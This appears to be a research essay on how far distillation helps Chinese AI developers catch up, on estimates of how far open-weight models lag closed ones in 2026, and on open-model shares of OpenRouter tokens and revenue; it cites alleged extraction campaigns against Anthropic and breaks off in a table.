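For competition between developers, the useful measure is how much computing power distillation saves. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Distillation narrows such a gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

Results from models trained on R1's outputs suggest that distillation saves a great deal of compute on some tests. Matching their GPQA score without R1's help would take several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH score would take several orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI distrusts these figures because they differ so much, and looks for cases where a model kept its abilities across many tests. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, using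 a recipe that included distillation, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models seem, judging by their speed, to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

One of these cases saved tokens and the other saved parameters, and neither saving converts easily into a number of chips. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts total compute several-fold, but calls the evidence weak. If the saving is four-fold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can do what would otherwise take four tenths, so it is behind by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten. The saving could be much larger for a single skill, such as competition mathematics, and a developer that cares only about that skill might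 catch up completely.

Leading developers also distil their own models, which reduces the advantage a follower gains from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in February 2026, describes how frontier developers keep some models for internal use and generate training data with them. It gives the example of a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. Buying answers from a rival's service appeals to a developer short of chips because the computation runs on the rival's chips and, unlike building a cluster, it requires no long-term commitment.

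### What the leader can hold back

Answers without reasoning make poor training material, so hiding the reasoning is an obvious defence against copying. OpenAI never showed the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning and then stopped, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Lambert expects data without the teacher's reasoning to be very hard to train on. But hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached an answer, and it doesn't stop anyone from training on the outputs of open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read.

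A developer can also keep its best model off the market or sell it only to chosen customers, so that others cannot query it and distil it. The developer gives up revenue, but holding the model back could be worth more than selling it if the model speeds up the developer's own research. Epoch AI expects that effect to grow over the next few years.

The need for reinforcement learning limits copying even if leaders do nothing to prevent it. A student model has to generate its own attempts, and answers from another model can't replace them. Interconnects estimates that generating these attempts accounts for most of the computing in this stage.

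### Copying methods and hiring people

A competitor can also copy the idea and do all the training itself. Sometimes knowing that something works is a large part of what it needs. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but said little about how it worked. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half the computing power. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute by Epoch AI's estimate, although the o1 figure is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within two weeks of o1's announcement.

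Copying probably does not close a ten-fold gap. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying were enough. As a rough guide from other industries, Epoch AI cites a finding that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2% to 3%.

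Methods also spread in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Those models usually come with papers explaining how they work, which researchers at richer companies can also read.

Hiring probably helps the leaders more than their followers. People have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, taking what they know with them. But the leaders can attract more researchers because they pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the OpenAI and Anthropic salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

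### The alleged campaigns

Much of what the public knows about large-scale distillation between competitors comes from the companies that sell the teacher models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) details its February accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate banking committee, the company made a larger accusation against Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the dates and counts, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic called the alleged extraction the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

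| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

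Anthropic bases its February attributions on network addresses and account records, some of which it matched to named researchers, and on information from other companies. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a quick switch would be unusual for an ordinary customer's software, and it is the best evidence in the disclosure that someone was collecting training data.

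OpenAI made a similar complaint in a February memo to a House of Representatives committee. The memo described DeepSeek employees writing code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), according to Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. By October Anthropic was attributing distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

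The June letter further weakens the inference that developers inside large technology groups have less need to distil. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology groups, and Anthropic now alleges that Alibaba collected more than the other three combined.

The Chinese government rejected the September advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling the accusations groundless and distillation a normal technical and commercial matter. The exchange came shortly before planned talks between the two countries, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The claim that distillation is normal has some support in America. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged during a trial this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at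 least to some extent, and testified that AI companies generally do this to one another.

The most specific claim concerns Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*). The dates make a large contribution from Fable unlikely, because Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot may have had time for a late round of supervised training on Fable's answers, but pretraining a model as large as K3 takes far longer than 37 days. Lambert concludes that distilling Fable probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. Earlier Claude models are more plausible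 teachers, since Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants a firmer response, describes the exchange counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified, and notes that they cover different periods. Its headline total is 44.8 million exchanges, but the four company figures add up to 45.35 million. Not every exchange is necessarily a training example, since some of the traffic may have been staff testing Claude or using it to write code.

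Above all, the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved. DeepSeek has the smallest number in the table and some of the best models, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that volume explains little. But Anthropic sees only the use of its own service, and DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models. One analysis of the words that particular models overuse suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch AI treats this analysis cautiously.

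Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. It thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, Olmo 3's supervised examples totaled 20 billion tokens. Interconnects dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, yet by the same assumption they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. But the Qwen models had more to gain. They were small and could barely reason until 4 billion tokens of good reasoning transformed them, whereas DeepSeek's main models already reasoned well. DeepSeek also allegedly used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers and rewrite sensitive ones.

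### Does distillation drive the catch-up?

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The September advisory went further and described distillation as the core of those companies' strategy, as gHale (2026) reports in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*. The argument rests largely on the fact that Chinese developers come close to American ones on benchmarks with far less compute. Something must make up the difference, and distillation is cheap and well documented. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call its influence plausibly significant in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, and give it priority mainly because they consider it unusually fixable. Even Just Security, which wants sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign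 improved a model.

Beren and Lambert think people who base policy on this argument misunderstand where capability comes from. In their account, the teacher's examples mostly give the student a start, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren adds that developers usually struggle less with getting started than with building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, checking answers reliably and keeping large training runs working, and that a teacher's transcripts don't solve these harder problems.

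A developer without a teacher can start by having its model attempt each problem many times, training it on the successes and repeating. Beren describes this as workable but somewhat wasteful. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries needs about a hundred attempts for each usable solution, where a strong teacher might need one. If the model never succeeds, the method produces nothing. Distillation should therefore matter most when a developer enters a field where its model almost never succeeds. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models were far ahead.

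Supporters of strict controls could accept all this and still worry, because the frontier keeps producing new fields of that kind. A teacher could help a student catch up sooner in each one, even if it adds little to the level the student finally reaches. This worry is weaker if there is a substitute for the closed American teacher, and Lambert thinks there often is. Researchers who build open reasoning datasets have found that the strongest model is frequently not the best teacher, and that a smaller one can work better for reasons nobody fully understands. Open-weight models have also become good enough to teach. Human experts are another substitute, but Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill*, which draws on visits to Chinese laboratories, reports that China has no equivalent of Scale or Mercor and that one team found the quality of local data vendors too low to use. The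 article predicts that such an industry will appear if there is demand, which would make losing access to American models a temporary setback.

People also disagree about whether a student model can outperform its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested this on ten computer-security scenarios with unpublished flaws, which a developer could not have trained for. GLM 5.1, which others allege to be a student of Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, and newer American models did better than both. The result refutes the memo's general claim if GLM 5.1 is Opus's student, and counts against the allegation if it isn't. In either case, GLM's developer must have added something Opus could not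 have supplied, most likely through reinforcement learning.

Most of the participants have something at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Beren's employer distils from other companies' models, and Lambert builds open models with distilled data, so both would lose from broad restrictions. Beren and Lambert's account of the mechanics is better supported by the published evidence, because R1-Zero and the published recipes show what reinforcement learning can do without a rival's help. Their conclusion that distillation matters little for the pace of catching up is much less secure. In the only direct comparison, on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilling from a teacher beat reinforcement learning by 25 points.

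### An experiment that would isolate the effect

No public experiment has measured how much distillation contributes to a frontier-scale model. Measuring this would take one base model, one set of prompts and four versions of the supervised training stage. The first version would skip that stage, as R1-Zero did. The second would train on the model's own filtered attempts, the third on answers from an open-weight teacher, and the fourth on answers from a closed frontier model. All four would then get the same reinforcement learning. Researchers would compare them on private tests in many subjects and record the compute each needed to reach a given score.

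If the versions differed after the supervised stage but converged by the end, Beren and Lambert would be right about the final level, and distillation would save the extra compute needed to converge. If the student trained by the closed teacher stayed ahead of the one trained by the open teacher, cutting off access to closed models would slow competitors. The researchers should repeat the test on a subject where the base model scores near zero, because a teacher ought to matter most there. They should also repeat it at several model sizes, because the R1 results suggest that small models benefit more.

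A company that owns a frontier model could run this without anyone's permission. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate related questions, including whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help.

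## How far open-weight models trail the closed ones

The capability lag is how long open-weight models take to reach a given score after a closed model does. During that time, customers who want that level of performance have to buy it from a closed developer. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from how people measure it.

### The lag of one model

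Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first publicly available closed model to score as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lag grows by a day every day and drops only when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

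The starting date matters too. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, gives 52 days.

The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight leader is released, and it grows until the next one. If a new leader appeared every 120 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would reach 184 days just before each new release and average 124 days, or about four months. In Raschka's series, the release-day lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model on 1 December.

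### Eight estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that since January 2023 open-weight models had reached each level of its Capabilities Index an average of about three months after closed models. The calculated lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average gap in score was 7 points. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

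In May 2026 Epoch AI changed the procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. To test significance, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Because the 5% rule counts uncertain cases as level, imprecise scores make the lag look shorter.

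CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It tested the model in April on nine benchmarks in five fields, gave each field equal weight, and committed to the set in advance. It then treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its reporting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before it, got 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

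In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models only on cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the simulation as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

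A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 40% or 45%, and an open-weight model doing the same. The recent gaps were roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose organisers keep the questions secret.

Two later results fall between these. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and similar on cybersecurity to Opus 4.6. Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index in October.

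| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since 2023, near-ties count as caught up | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Daily average for January to May, near-ties count | 4 months (6 if they don't) |
| Forum analysis | Mid-2026 | Score thresholds on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
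| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, one index | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

### Tests that developers can train for

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the public science test GPQA Diamond, where V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, so the disagreement is mostly about which tests to use. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. On the restricted version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, they scored 46% and 63%.

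Developers can train on published benchmark questions or close imitations, sometimes by accident, because the questions appear in web text. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, and cites it as one reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and is giving his impression of the model rather than a measurement.

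Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Closed developers have also had access to material from some private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which would inflate its models' scores.

No benchmark can settle how large the gap is in paid work. The forum authors guess that it is wider than on private tests, because closed developers see a greater variety of customers' problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

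### Indices, steps and missing models

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking can depend on the index. By Raschka's measure, it fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3. In Epoch AI's table, with data from September 2026, it roughly quadrupled. The first closed model to beat R1's score, OpenAI's o1, came out 34 days before R1, while GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's score 133 days before K3 came out. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no fixed set of benchmarks can compare models fairly over several years. An index that gives more weight to the skills of 2024 will rank R1 differently from one built around long agent tasks.

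Because closed models come out in discrete releases, a small change in an open model's score can also shift its measured lag by weeks. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. With another 1.3 points, it would have passed GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag, then measured against OpenAI's next release in April, would have been 84 days instead of 133. The 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of 84 to 217 days. The lag for a single model is therefore not reliable to within a month or two. CAISI's preliminary estimate of K3's cybersecurity ability is even less certain, because it is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

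Some of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI disappears when they score the same model. V4 Pro got 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. That gap nearly matches CAISI's finding. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0, a level closed models had first passed five months earlier. CAISI measured the best Chinese model it had tested, whereas Epoch AI's average follows whichever open-weight model is ahead on a given day.

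Every estimate leaves out models that developers haven't released publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class. Raschka counts the 175-day lag of Amazon's Ergo from the release of Fable 5. Counting from April would add about two months, if Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5. The lag behind public models is the right measure for customers, who can't buy unreleased ones, but it understates how far ahead the leading developers' own researchers are.

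Forecasts from these series have done badly. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index until the gap reached zero, which gave the date in the title. Dborin did not believe the forecast, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

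### The same lag can mean a wider gap

A lag in months says how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. To find how much better the leader is today, multiply the lag by the leader's rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards:

gap before = 6 × 4/12 = 2 points

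gap after = 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

The follower is four months behind in both cases, but the gap in points has more than doubled. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point raises engineers' productivity by 9%, which would have given the leader's engineers a 19% advantage before and would give them a 50% advantage now.

At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to its stricter six-month estimate of the lag than to its four-month headline figure.

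If an ability doubles every d months, the leader's ability is 2^(m/d) times that of a follower m months behind. Using data from METR, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long.

Open-weight models may now trail frontier models in cybersecurity by less time but by a larger margin in capability. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the slower rate, a lag of eight months, the middle of AISI's 2025 range, means frontier models can complete tasks twice as long as open-weight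 models can. At the faster rate, a lag of five and a half months, the middle of its 2026 range, means they can complete tasks 2.25 times as long. Part of the revision may reflect better measurement rather than faster progress. AISI also warns that its 2026 range does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A hospital preparing for attackers who use open-weight models needs to know how many months it has before those models catch up with today's closed ones. A company choosing a model today cares more about the difference in quality, measured in points, which can widen even as the lag in months shrinks.

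### Running and retraining a given capability

Capability also spreads when it gets cheaper to run. At list prices, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. But closed developers sell cheap models too. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar overall ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A customer who needs only that level of ability can buy it at a low price from an open-weight or a closed developer.

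Kimi K3 needs a rack of data-centre chips, but much smaller models can run on a home computer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from at most a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models*. Three small models in its September 2026 table give a more recent comparison.

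| Small model | Released | Index score | First closed model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

The lag on consumer hardware was therefore about a year in spring 2026, three times Epoch AI's four-month figure for the largest open-weight models. It may have lengthened since 2025, but three models are too few to tell. The margin of error on Qwen's score alone is consistent with a lag of 8 to 16 months. When Qwen came out, the best closed model was 13.5 points ahead of it.

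Training a model from scratch to a given capability has also become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5.5 × 10^23 to train gpt-oss-20b, released 29 months later. The newer model scores about ten points higher with one thirty-eighth of the computing. That is at least a 4.5-fold saving each year, before counting cheaper chips. An outsider would probably save less, because OpenAI had stronger models to generate training data for gpt-oss-20b, and the estimate leaves out the computing used to train those models.

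### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling training costs, only one of which clearly favors diffusion. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the developer that spends the most.

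Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model to some level today, and efficiency improves fourfold each year. Two years later the same level costs $6.25 million, which many more companies and some universities could pay. But a developer that still spends $100 million now gets 16 times as much effective compute, and a more capable model. Effective compute is spending multiplied by efficiency, so if two developers are equally efficient, the ratio between them depends only on what they spend:

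(spending of leader × efficiency) / (spending of follower × efficiency) = spending of leader / spending of follower

A leader that spends ten times as much therefore keeps a tenfold advantage in effective compute, no matter how cheap training becomes. That advantage is worth about 15 points on Epoch AI's index, where each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has added about 6.5 points.

Faster efficiency gains shorten the time the follower takes to reach the leader's present level. If efficiency improves fourfold a year and both developers also triple their spending every year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the follower gets there after ln 10/ln 12 years, or about 11 months. If efficiency improved eightfold a year instead, the wait would be under nine months, though the follower would still be 15 points behind on any given day.

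The measured gap of 8 points corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference in effective compute, much less than the tenfold difference in spending between Anthropic and some of its Chinese competitors. Either the trailing labs get more effective compute for their money, or the leaders use much of their compute for things the index does not measure. Distillation could explain part of the discrepancy. The comparison does not apply to those who download published weights, since they have no training to pay for.

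Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the largest spenders will usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will reach them later at lower cost. How much the leader gains from being first depends on the task. Where a cheap model is good enough, the access effect matters more than the lead. In trading, or in a race to find a software flaw before its owner fixes it, a slightly better model than a rival's can decide the outcome. Cheaper training does not remove that advantage as long as the leader keeps outspending everyone else.

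## Who earns the money and owns the computing power

Capability has spread to many parties, but revenue and computing power have not necessarily spread too, so tokens, dollars and chips need to be counted separately.

### Tokens and revenue in 2025

Closed developers publish little about who uses their models, so economists study marketplaces that sell access to many models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily figures from one such marketplace, OpenRouter, between May and September 2025, when OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for about 80% of its tokens and 96% of its revenue. In the week of 14 September, OpenRouter customers spent $2.70 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the open-weight developer with the highest sales.

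That summer, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 87% less, $0.23, for open-weight ones. Competition between hosts probably explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and could undercut each other, while Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price. But outsiders don't know what it costs to serve a closed model, so they can't tell how much of the $1.86 is profit.

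The two shares are linked by simple arithmetic. If open-weight models handle a fraction t of the tokens and charge a fraction p of the closed price, their share of revenue is

t·p / (t·p + 1 − t)

Over the whole study, open-weight models processed about 21% of tokens at about 16% of the price per token of closed models, which gives them 4% of revenue. At that relative price, they would need 86% of all tokens to earn half of the revenue.

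### What customers could have saved

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could have saved. For each week from June to August and each closed model, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue then calculated how much customers would have saved if all of a closed model's traffic had moved to a better and cheaper open model wherever one existed. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several candidates. The estimated savings ranged from 57% to 80% of spending, with a median of 70.6%.

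They then applied the median to the whole market for 2025:

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

The $35.1 billion estimate starts from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of technical leaders at 150 companies, which put the market at $8.6 billion for the first half of the year. Nagle and Yue extended that figure by assuming exponential growth. Two other methods gave market sizes of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, so the full range of estimated savings is $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

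The estimate assumes that customers elsewhere choose as OpenRouter's do. Nagle and Yue call this a very strong assumption, but think it makes their figure too low, because people who sign up to a marketplace are unusually willing to try alternatives. The estimate also assumes that benchmark scores capture everything customers care about and that switching models has no costs, and both assumptions push the figure up. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, an article for MIT's business school, that Nagle considers switching costs a valid reason to stay with a model.

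Customers could also have made part of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models. Nagle and Yue found that if open-weight models vanished, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, because they could switch to cheap closed models. This estimate leaves out any pressure that open-weight models put on closed prices. The $24.8 billion is more plausible as an estimate of what customers pay for convenience, habit and qualities that benchmarks miss than as a measure of waste.

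### Customers who use several models

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used OpenRouter data from January to April 2025 to test whether customers treat models as interchangeable. If they did, the best model at each price would take nearly all the demand. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in two popular programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on one coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4%).

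Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took users from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking users from competitors. Both programming tools used a mix of models, which economists call multi-homing. Fradkin concludes that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so a developer can charge more than its costs without having the best model. But the study covers only three launches, and an app can use several models even if each of its users prefers just one.

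Multi-homing works against the tipping that some theories predict, because a customer who already uses four developers can try a fifth without dropping the others. It also makes a developer's revenue less secure, since the customer can move part of its work elsewhere at any time.

How demand responds to price is harder to establish. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic up to November 2025, and the venture investor Tunguz (2025) took their results to mean that even drastic price differences don't fully shift demand. But better models usually cost more, so comparing prices and usage across models mixes the effects of price and quality. Fradkin points out that a proper test needs changes in the price of a single model, and has since worked with Mert Demirer, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng to extend the research to supply and demand.

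### Open-weight tokens in 2026

By late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who worked at OpenRouter and at Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, described a share of roughly 30% as an equilibrium. Chinese models had grown from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens to nearly 30% in some weeks.

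Closed models lost their lead on OpenRouter within a few months. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily counts for the ten largest developers, shows closed models ahead 60–40 in March and open models ahead by the same margin by mid-June. Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens from named models in a June snapshot. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for more than half of usage by July.

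These counts leave out what companies buy directly from developers, conversations in ChatGPT and other apps, and open-weight models that companies run on their own machines. The rankings also focus on the largest developers. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) covers only the top nine and warns that token counts understate developers whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more than others'.

OpenRouter is also small. Asplund's firm, Sacra, estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. In November 2025 OpenRouter charged customers a 5.5% fee on the credits they bought. If that was still its fee and its only income, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through it.

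The cloud company Vercel runs a similar service for businesses that build AI into their products, and publishes both token volume and spending. Its figures, from *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), appear below next to Nagle and Yue's. Vercel's relative prices come from solving the revenue formula for p.

| Marketplace and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price relative to closed models |
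|---|---|---|---|
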